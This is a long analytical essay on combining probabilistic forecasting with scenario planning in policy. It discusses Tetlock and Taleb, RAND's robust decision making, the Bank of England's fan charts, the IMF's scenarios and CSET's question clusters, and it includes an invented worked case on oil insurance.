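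Tetlock and colleagues reply that forecasting and preparing for shocks are complementary. Skilled forecasters are better at telling real dangers from false alarms, while policymakers decide how many false alarms they will tolerate to avoid missing a disaster. In an illustration based on tournament results, to catch 84% of real dangers, superforecasters would raise an alarm in 50% of harmless cases and ordinary forecasters in 67%. To catch 99%, those rates would rise to 90% and 96%.

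These figures only partly support the reply. Better forecasters help a lot when the user can tolerate a few misses, but only a little when the user wants to miss almost nothing, as Taleb does with pandemics.

Tetlock and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that precaution needs probabilities too. The 2020 paper limits strict precaution to systemic risks that multiply, such as contagion, and requires "evidence of no harm" for them. But campaigners can tell stories in which genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, cause systemic disaster. Anyone who acts on some of these stories and dismisses others has judged how likely they are, and it is better to state that judgement so others can challenge it.

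In their 2023 reply, Taleb and colleagues denied that the two approaches are complementary. They asked whether anyone would act differently if the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15% to 17%. Few people would, and superforecasters can't reliably make distinctions that fine. But forecasters might detect a rise in pandemic risk from 1% to 10%, which is Tetlock's example, and a president should act on it. The objection therefore succeeds against a confident distribution of deaths in a war between the United States and China, but it is much weaker against a probability that a ceasefire will last until spring, because forecasters have a track record on questions of that kind.

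### Choosing a plan without a forecast

Some planners would avoid forecasts even where forecasters have a fair record. These planners work under deep uncertainty. In a 2012 review of RAND's national security work, Paul Davis of RAND defines this as not knowing with confidence at least one of three things: which model describes the situation, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes.

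Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, argue that the usual process, in which analysts predict and officials then act, goes wrong in such cases. Either the parties argue about the forecast instead of the plan, or they agree on a forecast and choose a plan that fails if the forecast is wrong. People who disagree about the future may still agree on a plan, so it makes sense to start with the plan. RAND's method for this, robust decision making, has four steps, which planners repeat until they are satisfied.

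First, the people involved agree on their goals, the plans they could adopt and what they are unsure about. Analysts then use a computer model to test each plan in hundreds or thousands of different futures. Next, they use statistics to find the conditions that separate the futures where a plan succeeds from those where it fails. Finally, the planners revise the plan to handle those conditions, compare the costs of the alternatives, and test again.

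A water agency in Southern California used the method in 2007 to re-examine a plan that ran to 2030 and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures and counted it as a failure if costs were at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120. RAND found that failure required three conditions at once: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least a 3% drop in the share that seeped into underground reserves, and larger effects of climate change on imported water than the agency expected.

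The agency could then change the plan without deciding how likely a dry future was. If it kept the same plan but checked supply against demand every five years and corrected any large gap, failures fell to about 30. It chose a version that also expanded recycling and storage early, which cut failures to 25.

The 60% and 12.5% figures depend on how the analysts chose the 200 futures, so they don't show that the risk fell from one to the other. The futures also varied only in ways the model allowed. The account of the method's success comes from RAND, which developed the method.

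Davis accepts that surprises will happen, so he wants plans that can serve new purposes, adapt to new circumstances and withstand shocks. He considers these hedges more valuable than a final improvement to the plan for the expected case. Wright and Goodwin would similarly judge options by how flexible and diverse they are and whether their losses can be insured.

### Regret, and the return of probabilities

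Decision-makers can compare plans without probabilities by calculating regret, which is how much more a plan costs in a given future than the best plan for that future. Suppose B's government is considering three plans. The table shows each plan's total cost in billions of dollars, including war damage, with the regret in brackets.

| Plan | A doesn't attack | Short war | Long war | Largest regret |
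|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep present forces | 0 (0) | 10 (5) | 40 (26) | 26 |
| Fortify the border | 3 (3) | 5 (0) | 20 (6) | 6 |
| Double the army | 9 (9) | 10 (5) | 14 (0) | 9 |

No plan is best in every future. A government that chose the plan with the smallest maximum regret (the minimax regret rule) would fortify the border without needing to estimate how likely war was.

But the rule gives the same answer whether the chance of war is 1% or 90%. Suppose the forecast is 70% for no attack, 22% for a short war and 8% for a long one. The average cost of fortifying is then

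0.70 × 3 + 0.22 × 5 + 0.08 × 20 = $4.8 billion,

compared with $5.4 billion for keeping present forces and $9.6 billion for doubling the army. If the chance of war is only 10%, divided between short and long wars in the same proportion, fortifying costs $3.6 billion on average and keeping present forces costs $1.8 billion. The government would be paying twice as much to avoid a regret it is unlikely to feel.

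Another odd feature of minimax regret is that adding an option can change which of the existing options is preferred, even if the new one is rejected. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth plan, ceding the disputed land, which would cost $10 billion in every case and remove A's reason to fight. The cheapest result when A wants a long war is now $10 billion instead of $14 billion, so the largest regret from fortifying rises to $10 billion. The largest regret from doubling the army is still $9 billion, so the government switches from fortifying to doubling the army.

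B's analysts can use probabilities in a less demanding way by working out how likely war would have to be to change the choice. If the relative chances of a short and a long war stay the same, keeping present forces is cheapest on average when the chance of war is below 25%, and fortifying is cheapest when it is above 25%. Doubling the army is cheapest only if the chance of a long war is at least 45% to 50%, depending on how likely a short war is. Two experts who put the chance of war at 15% and 35% would still have to settle their disagreement, but two who put it at 30% and 60% would not, because fortifying is cheapest at both estimates.

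In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a programme that shared insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. RAND tested thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors to see whether the programme would save taxpayers money. The two factors that mattered most were how much Congress would pay uninsured owners after an attack and the likelihood of an attack that caused more than $40 billion in losses, about twice the losses on 11 September 2001.

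The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing, and concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues report that it saved money under almost any other assumption, and Congress renewed it. Lempert's team still started with a forecast, an insurance-risk company's estimate of the likelihood of attacks, and asked how wrong it would have to be to reverse the conclusion.

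Planners can do without probabilities only if one plan is at least as good as the others in every future. Otherwise someone has to decide how much worse a result to accept in the likely futures in exchange for protection in the unlikely ones. Robust decision making narrows that question and often shows that a rough answer is enough. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the method's aim as improving decisions rather than predictions. That is a sensible priority, but in B's case the better decision depends on whether the chance of war is above or below 25%.

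### The Bank of England's fan charts

A third group of critics accepts that forecasters can produce useful distributions but doubts that decision-makers will use them. In these critics' view, decision-makers want one number, so they take only the middle of a distribution or ignore it entirely. The critics conclude that the extra work is wasted and may even do harm by letting forecasters claim afterwards that they had allowed for everything.

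The longest test comes from the Bank of England, which has published fan charts since 1996. These show a central projection for inflation inside shaded bands that widen further into the future. In principle, the fan gives readers a full distribution at a glance. But the Bank, like many others, failed to foresee the lasting rise in inflation after the Covid pandemic, and it asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His report, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke 2024), appeared in April 2024.

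Aikman and Barwell (2026), who collected reactions to the review, list its main recommendations as retiring the fan chart, using more scenarios and giving less prominence to the central forecast. The Bank of England said it accepted them all, according to MNI's *Bernanke Backs BOE Scenarios, Axing Fan Charts*. In a speech about the change, a Bank policymaker admitted that communicating through a forecast had risked suggesting more certainty than its rate-setting committee had. This supports the critics, because the Bank had been publishing its forecasts with fan charts for decades.

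Yet in October 2025, *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) announced that the Bank would keep the fan chart "for now", but change what it meant. The committee had previously tilted the fan to show whether it thought inflation was more likely to be too high or too low. From then on, the fan's width would be based only on past forecast errors, and the committee would describe the balance of risks in words.

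The war with Iran then led the Bank of England to drop its central forecast for one report. Its April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) instead offered three scenarios, A, B and C, with progressively worse energy shocks. Reuters (2026) labelled A the least inflationary, with inflation peaking at a little over 3.5% at the end of the year.

Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, defended both the forecast and the fan two months later. In Taylor (2026), in *Central reservations*, he argued that a scenario is always a departure from some central case, and that the uncertainty remains when the chart disappears: "the fan is still there". He also passed on a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former member, that people shown an odd number of scenarios may wrongly take the middle one as the forecast. (In a collection of responses to the review, King's College London's *The Bernanke Review into the Bank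 of England's forecast process*, Goodhart had called his own contribution "The Grass Is Always Greener: Farewell Fan Charts, Welcome Scenarios".)

Taylor added that the Bank's staff had set the energy prices in scenario C at roughly the 95th percentile of what options traders expected, which makes them close to a one-in-twenty extreme. This detail would have helped readers in April, because someone who saw only three scenarios might give C a third of the probability. Taylor suggested giving the public guidance on how probability is spread across the scenarios.

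The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November gives a central projection, in which inflation is 4.0% at the end of 2027, and two scenarios, in which it is 5.5% and 3.6%, without assigning a probability to either scenario. The report still includes fan charts, and the Bank expects the actual figures to fall inside the fan on 90 of 100 occasions. But the Bank calculated the fan's width from forecast errors since 2004, excluding those made during the pandemic, so the 90% depends on no comparable shock occurring.

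Central Banking's *BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members* reports that former members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee still consider scenarios the best approach. Even so, more than two years after Bernanke's advice, the Bank publishes a single line, a distribution and a set of scenarios together. Its experience shows that a chart of the distribution doesn't stop people from fixing on the central line, but it doesn't show that they understand scenarios any better.

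### The IMF's "reference forecast"

The International Monetary Fund faced the same problem in April 2026, when its *World Economic Outlook* (2026) presented a "reference forecast" and two worse scenarios in place of the usual baseline.

| Case | Assumption | World growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference forecast | The war stays limited and disruption fades by mid-2026 | 3.1% |
| Adverse scenario | Energy prices rise further and stay high for longer | 2.5% |
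| Severe scenario | The war does more damage to the region's energy infrastructure | about 2% |

The executive summary gives no numerical probability for any of them. It adds only that the worse scenarios become more likely as hostilities continue.

The change of name matters because 3.1% is the growth forecast if the war stays limited, not an average over all possible outcomes. If the adverse scenario had a 30% chance and the severe one 10%, the weighted average of the three cases would be 2.8%. Reporting that the IMF "expects growth of 3.1%" would omit the condition that the war stays limited, which was the most uncertain part of the forecast and proved wrong. In November the Bank of England described a conflict in its ninth month, with oil at about $108 a barrel, around 70% above its prewar price.

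The IMF had good reason not to give probabilities in the first weeks of a war, when the facts were changing faster than it could publish. But it also called for policies that are "robust to alternative states of the world", and a finance minister can't tell from three growth rates how much to spend on protection against the worst case. Even a rough probability for the severe scenario, such as 5% to 15%, would have given the minister an initial basis for that decision.

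### Why officials ignored the tournaments

The strongest evidence that officials don't use probabilities comes from the US government's forecasting tournaments. *Forecasting in Policymaking* (Spokojny, 2022) cites a study that found policymakers essentially ignored the forecasts from the intelligence community's tournament and a similar project. Spokojny knew of no part of the foreign-policy process that was using such methods.

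Officials' neglect of forecasting tournaments is a serious problem for forecasters, but poor evidence against distributions. The tournaments mostly produced single probabilities for yes-or-no questions, so the complexity of full distributions can't explain why officials ignored them. Spokojny blames how forecasters delivered their results. Forecasters assumed that officials would seek out accurate numbers once they were published. But officials had no part in choosing the questions, could pick out the forecasts that suited them, and had their own ways of reaching decisions.

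He considers four ways to bring forecasts into policy. Governments could simply make the forecasts available, as they did before. They could set up early-warning teams for particular dangers, such as mass killings, although officials might ignore those too. They could ask forecasters how likely each proposed policy is to succeed. Or they could break every policy into questions for forecasters, which he thinks would take too many resources for the foreseeable future.

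The third option fits B's decision well. Forecasters would estimate the chance that A attacks if B fortifies the border, and the chance if it doesn't. B's government needs both figures because fortifications might deter A, a possibility the regret table left out. Officials would also have to state in advance what would count as success. Spokojny expects them to resist this requirement as an intrusion, and he notes that nobody has rigorously tested whether such conditional forecasts work.

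Officials may also have incentives to ignore a warning, however well a forecaster presents it. Wright and Goodwin observe that nobody gets credit for preventing a disaster, while the cost of prevention is immediate. They doubt that airlines would have paid for armoured cockpit doors before September 2001.

Taleb and colleagues, drawing on their experience in insurance and risk management, write that decision-makers are usually poorly equipped to handle probabilities. Survey experiments by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, in which numbers made national security professionals more cautious, are more encouraging. However, those professionals were answering a survey and did not have to consider ministers or budgets. Together, the evidence suggests that officials can use probabilities but seldom will unless the probabilities are given in answer to a question they have asked.

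### When one number is enough

A user who wants only one number is sometimes right. When the stakes are low, the mistakes a distribution would prevent may be too minor to justify the work of producing it. An aid agency that can return unused tents at little cost, and get more within a day, can order its best guess of how many it needs and then adjust.

One number can also be enough when errors in either direction are equally bad, even if the stakes are high. Suppose a central bank has an inflation target of 2%, treats the harm from a miss as the square of its size, and knows exactly how far its interest rate will lower inflation. If inflation would otherwise be 4%, the bank should lower it by two points. It should do the same if inflation would otherwise be 3% or 5%, with equal chances. The spread makes a miss more likely but doesn't change the best action. If the bank considered overshooting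 the target worse than undershooting it, it should lower inflation by more than two points in the second case, and it would need to know the spread.

The bank also has to receive the right number, which here is the mean. Dhami and colleagues add that a central bank could set policy mechanically from one projection only in an idealised world where it knew that only changes in demand were driving the economy and knew how its own policy would work. Conditions are very different when a war disrupts energy supplies.

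Finally, the action may be the same across the whole plausible range. This is true for B's government if every serious estimate of the chance of war is above 25%. B's finance ministry might still need the full distribution of costs to decide how much to borrow if the war is long.

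## Combining scenarios with probabilities in one worked case

Planners often want both a set of possible futures and some idea of which one is approaching. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose using scenarios to supply the futures and short-range forecasts to track them. The essay first appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2020. The two come from different sides of the argument, as Peter Scoblic advises organisations on foresight and Philip Tetlock led the Good Judgment Project.

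### Question clusters

Scoblic and Tetlock think each method makes up for a weakness in the other. A set of scenarios in which China rises, declines or does something in between gives a government too little to act on. A forecast of whether a clash in the South China Sea will kill at least two Americans by December is exact but narrow. The government wants to know how far China will threaten American interests over the coming decades, but that question is too imprecise to forecast. By their test, a clairvoyant should be able to answer a good question without asking what it meant.

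They would connect scenarios and probabilities with question clusters, which are groups of short-run questions whose answers suggest which scenario is approaching. For example, they took four scenarios for China in 2050 from a RAND report: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Their cluster for "Triumphant China" included whether China would control Itu Aba, a South China Sea island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. No single answer should settle anyone's view of 2050, but if the forecasts for a whole cluster move in the same direction, the government may want to adjust its strategy. As the outcomes become known, planners revise the scenarios and write new questions.

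Intelligence agencies have long watched for signs of an attack, such as large troop manoeuvres. Scoblic and Tetlock see two problems with this. The first is that people who have imagined a future tend to notice evidence for it. In the interview *The Only Winning Move*, Scoblic warns that this can happen even to planners who insist that their scenarios are not predictions. The second is that analysts are bad at telling which events matter. A study of nearly two million US State Department cables from the 1970s found that diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of the events they reported.

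Clusters should reduce both problems. Exact wording stops an analyst from deciding afterwards that a small exercise was a large manoeuvre. Questions that could count against a scenario make it harder to look only for support, and a varied set limits the damage from one badly chosen question. A government can also act when the forecast probability of an event rises, before it happens. These are good reasons to prefer clusters to a loose list of warning signs, but choosing the questions still takes the same judgement about what matters that the diplomats lacked.

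### The replies in Foresight

The forecasting journal Foresight (2021) reprinted the essay with six commentaries, and Tetlock and Scoblic replied in the next issue with *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021). According to its abstract, several commentators doubted that the methods could be combined under deep uncertainty, because risk can be quantified and uncertainty perhaps can't. This objection is weak against a forecast of who will control an island in December, but much stronger against using the answer to revise the chance of a triumphant China in 2050.

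Robert Fildes, one of the six, returned to the subject later in *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting*. He recalls that the commentators accepted that superforecasters have real skill but thought it too slight to make the difference. He finds it more plausible to have superforecasters check whether scenarios still fit events, so that planners can drop those that don't. He also describes a study of the Syrian refugee crisis by Wicke and colleagues, in which people wrote scenarios and made forecasts from them. The accuracy of the forecasts was not linked to the quality of the scenarios. Fildes finds this surprising and wants to know whether it holds more widely. If this does hold, the quality of a scenario is no reason to trust the forecasts made from it.

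Paul Goodwin, another of the six, was more favourable to combining the methods, at least in *Scenarios and Forecasts* (Goodwin, 2019). In *Can Narrative-Based Scenarios Support Quantitative Judgmental Forecasting?*, Goodwin and Wright argue that people accept a forecast more readily when a scenario shows the reasoning behind it. That would be useful, because officials thoroughly ignored the bare numbers from the forecasting tournaments.

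### A trial at Georgetown

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had begun trying a simplified version before the essay appeared. *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020) described three futures for technology and security.

| Scenario for 2025 | US–China tensions | AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic & Securitized | High | Weak |
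| Virtually Integrated | Low | Booming |
| Tense Economic-Security Balance | High | Booming |

In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) left out the fourth combination, low tensions and a weak industry, because they judged it unlikely after consulting experts.

For each scenario, the researchers listed trends that should precede it and found figures that measured those trends. They then asked the users of Foretell, CSET's forecasting site, to predict the figures. What interested them was "trend departure", the gap between a forecast and a projection of past values, divided by the width of the projection's 95% range. For US–China trade in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, the range was $151 billion wide, and the crowd expected $510 billion. The forecast trend departure was therefore

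(510 − 635) ÷ 151 = −0.8.

Trade turned out to be $560 billion, a departure of −0.5. The crowd correctly expected trade to fall below the trend but overestimated how far.

Combining the figures was harder. Four measures of US–China tension had forecast departures of 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, which average about 0.6. Page and colleagues point out that putting half the weight on trade and a tenth on Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace would give 0.8. They decided not to score whole scenarios, because with so few trends the choice of trends and weights would magnify the errors.

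Their results show why this was wise. The researchers read the forecasts as giving similar support to the two high-tension scenarios. But the crowd also expected remote jobs for software engineers to exceed their trend by 5.2, far more than any other figure, and growth in remote work was a sign of *Virtually Integrated*. A plain average of each scenario's trends would have clearly favoured *Virtually Integrated*, the scenario the researchers thought the world was moving away from, with a score of about 0.9, compared with 0.3 for *Tense Economic-Security Balance* and −0.9 for *Domestic & Securitized*.

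By 2025 the AI industry was booming and US–China tensions were high, as in *Tense Economic-Security Balance*. This is mildly encouraging, but leaning toward the right one of three scenarios in a single case is little evidence that a method works.

CSET also used the approach on a disagreement about whether relations between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley would improve. It surveyed 17 people with a stake in the question and compared their forecasts with those of nearly 400 Foretell users. The optimists differed most clearly from the others on three figures, including the revenue of large technology companies, and the Foretell users sided with the others on all three. Nearly half of the optimists, but none of the others, also believed that a stronger technology sector would improve the relationship. Forecasters can't resolve that disagreement by estimating how strong the sector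 will be, because it is about how the sector's strength would affect the relationship.

### Integrated strategic forecasting

Foretell's successors were INFER, a programme at the University of Maryland, and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In 2026 Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus published a fuller procedure, which they call integrated strategic forecasting. The table applies its five steps to a country that imports its oil through a strait.

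| Step | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Agree on the issue, the goals, the period and who should take part | How can the finance ministry protect its budget from expensive oil over the next six months? |
| Scenario-based decomposition | Write scenarios, break them into drivers and signals, and turn the signals into questions with definite answers | Will marine insurers withdraw cover for ships in the strait by 30 April? |
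| Forecasting map | Arrange the questions by driver and decide which matter most | The question about insurers ranks above one about a yearly naval exercise |
| Reintegration and tracking | Feed the forecasts and the reasons for them back into the scenarios, and re-examine the scenarios after a surprising answer | A withdrawal of cover makes a long closure more likely |
| Resolution and repetition | Brief officials in time for their planning, then start again | The ministry revises its plans before the next budget |

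Managers, subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results take part. The middle of the procedure resembles the initiative's earlier issue decomposition, except that the experts start from finished scenarios and must return to them.

AI tools can draft the map, so experts don't have to start from scratch. Metaculus has published a map of how the AI industry would change once companies had released AI agents as desktop products, which its AI produced in a tool called Radiant. AI forecasters can also supply the probabilities. This may matter more because, as Alexander notes, prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest, and a cluster needs specialised ones. But when Dai and colleagues tested AI models on choosing questions that would move a market price, the best barely beat a baseline of random moments. Experts should therefore treat an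 AI's map as a draft, and check what it leaves out and whether each answer would favour one scenario over another.

RAND has closed the Forecasting Initiative, which developed this procedure, and keeps only an archive with 298 scored questions. RAND researchers still want intelligence analysts to combine scenarios with probabilities. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as an addition to scenario planning and other established techniques, not a replacement for them.

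### An invented case: oil and a threatened strait

This case and its figures are invented. A coastal state threatens to close a strait. The finance ministry of an oil-importing country can pay $4 million for insurance that will save it $50 million if oil averages more than $110 a barrel over the next six months.

The ministry's planners write three scenarios that don't overlap. In a short disruption, most traffic stops for less than a month, and in a long closure it stops for a month or more. The third scenario covers anything else that could upset the oil market. Forecasters then estimate the probability of each scenario, the average oil price it would bring and the chance that the price would exceed $110.

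| Scenario | Probability | Average price | Chance of exceeding $110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 70% | $70 | 1% |
| Short disruption | 20% | $90 | 10% |
| Long closure | 8% | $130 | 80% |
| Something else | 2% | $100 | 30% |

The mean price weights each scenario's average by its probability:

0.70 × 70 + 0.20 × 90 + 0.08 × 130 + 0.02 × 100 = $79.40.

The overall chance of exceeding $110 is

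0.70 × 1% + 0.20 × 10% + 0.08 × 80% + 0.02 × 30% = 9.7%.

On average, the insurance will save the ministry 9.7% of $50 million, or $4.85 million, which is more than it costs. If the ministry planned only for the most likely scenario, no disruption, it would value the insurance at $0.5 million and turn it down. If it planned only for a long closure, it would value the insurance at $40 million and overpay. The ministry can't decide from the mean price either, since $79.40 is far below $110. The long closure accounts for about two-thirds of the risk that the price exceeds $110, although the forecasters give that scenario only an 8% chance.

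Marine insurers then stop covering ships in the strait. The forecasters had estimated in advance how likely this was in each scenario, so the planners can apply Bayes' rule. They multiply each scenario's probability by the chance of insurers stopping cover in that scenario, then divide each product by the sum of the products, 17.7%.

| Scenario | Before | Chance that insurers withdraw | Product | After |
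|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 70% | 5% | 3.5% | 20% |
| Short disruption | 20% | 40% | 8.0% | 45% |
| Long closure | 8% | 70% | 5.6% | 32% |
| Something else | 2% | 30% | 0.6% | 3% |

With the new weights, the mean price rises to about $99 and the chance of exceeding $110 to about 31%. The ministry's insurance is now worth $15.5 million, but whoever sells it will have seen the same news and probably raised the premium.

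If the insurers had kept covering ships until the deadline, the chance of exceeding $110 would have fallen to 5.1%, and the ministry's insurance would have been worth less than its $4 million price. The ministry therefore had a reason to wait for the news before buying. Buying at once was worth $0.85 million on average. Waiting and buying only after a withdrawal was worth about $2 million if the price stayed at $4 million, because it gave the ministry a 17.7% chance of gaining $11.5 million. Waiting would have been worse than buying at once if the seller charged more than about $10.7 million after a withdrawal.

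The ministry can also act on a forecast of the withdrawal. Suppose the insurers are still covering ships, but forecasters raise the chance of a withdrawal from 17.7% to 40%. The chance of exceeding $110 becomes

0.40 × 31.0% + 0.60 × 5.1% ≈ 15.5%.

Scoblic and Tetlock hope to get this early warning from clusters, and it comes while the ministry's insurance may still be cheap. The formula works only if whatever changed the forecasters' minds matters solely through its effect on the marine insurers. If the forecasters had learned that the coastal state was laying mines, the planners would need to update on the mines directly.

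The example also assumes that a withdrawal of cover changes the scenarios' probabilities but not the prices within them. In reality, higher shipping costs could raise the price of oil even in a short disruption, so the planners would have to revise the prices too.

### Weights, distant futures and surprises

The ministry's first decision depends heavily on the probability given to a long closure, which nobody can check. If the forecasters had given it 5% instead of 8% and moved the other three percentage points to no disruption, the chance of exceeding $110 would have been 7.3%. The insurance would then have been worth about $3.7 million, less than its price. The decision changes when the chance of a long closure falls to just under 6%, and few people can reliably tell a 5% chance from an 8% one.

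After the marine insurers withdraw, the decision is much less sensitive. Suppose the insurers often overreact and would withdraw in 20% of cases without a disruption instead of 5%. The chance of exceeding $110 would still be about 20%, which would make the ministry's insurance worth about $10 million. Planners should run such checks on every important weight and tell the ministry which ones could reverse its decision.

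The case suits the method because the scenarios end in six months and the indicator is closely connected to the outcome. China in 2050 is a much harder subject. Suppose planners give "Triumphant China" a 25% chance, and think China has a 12% chance of seizing Itu Aba by the deadline if that scenario is unfolding and a 10% chance otherwise. Even a seizure, which would be a major international crisis, would raise the probability of "Triumphant China" only to 29%.

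Ten independent answers of the same strength would raise it to 67%, which is the argument for using a cluster. But nobody has a record of rising powers that would let them distinguish 12% from 10%, and if the true figure is 10% either way, the ten answers provide no evidence. Taiwan kept the island, and China's growth in 2023 was far below 10%. Both results were likely in any of the four scenarios, so they provided very little evidence about 2050.

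Scoblic and Tetlock acknowledge that even the best forecasters become hard to distinguish from random guessing three to five years ahead. Clusters of short-run questions avoid this problem when forecasting each answer, but linking those answers to a scenario still requires a judgement about the distant future.

Surprises cause a different problem, because Bayes' rule always divides 100% among the futures on the list. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a dozen foreign ports. The finance ministry's planners would have given this a 0.1% chance with no disruption, 0.2% in a short disruption and 2% in a long closure. They would have given it 2% under "something else" as well, since that class could contain many different events. Starting from the original weights, the calculation raises the probability of a long closure from 8% to 52%.

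Yet the planners would have given the attack only about one chance in 320 overall. An event that unlikely suggests their list is missing a scenario, such as a campaign by a different country against world trade, so they should rewrite the scenarios before they use the 52%. Integrated strategic forecasting calls for re-examining key assumptions after a surprising answer, but the questions on the planners' map may not cover the attack, so someone also has to watch for events outside the map.

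### What researchers have tested

Only one evaluation bears directly on these methods, and it covers only the short-run forecasts. In March 2021, CSET compared the Foretell crowd's forecasts with projections from past data on the first 16 figures for which it had results. The crowd's average error, measured as trend departure, was 0.28, compared with 0.54 for the projections. The crowd was closer on nine figures and the projections on two, while the other five were practically ties.

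More than a third of the crowd's advantage came from remote jobs for software engineers, which soared during the pandemic. The forecasters knew about the pandemic, which a projection from past data could not take into account. This is an advantage of human judgement, but a crowd won't always have such an obvious clue. CSET adds that the sample was small and that, on some questions, forecasters may have seen data from the period they were forecasting.

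No study appears to have tested the whole method, from writing scenarios to making a better decision. Researchers could do so without waiting until 2050 by giving several teams the same problem with a one-year horizon. Some teams would forecast the outcomes directly, while others would work through scenarios and question clusters. The researchers would then score the probabilities that both groups assigned to the same list of outcomes. If the direct forecasts scored just as well, the scenarios would justify the extra work only by revealing dangers the other teams had missed or by making officials more willing to use the forecasts.
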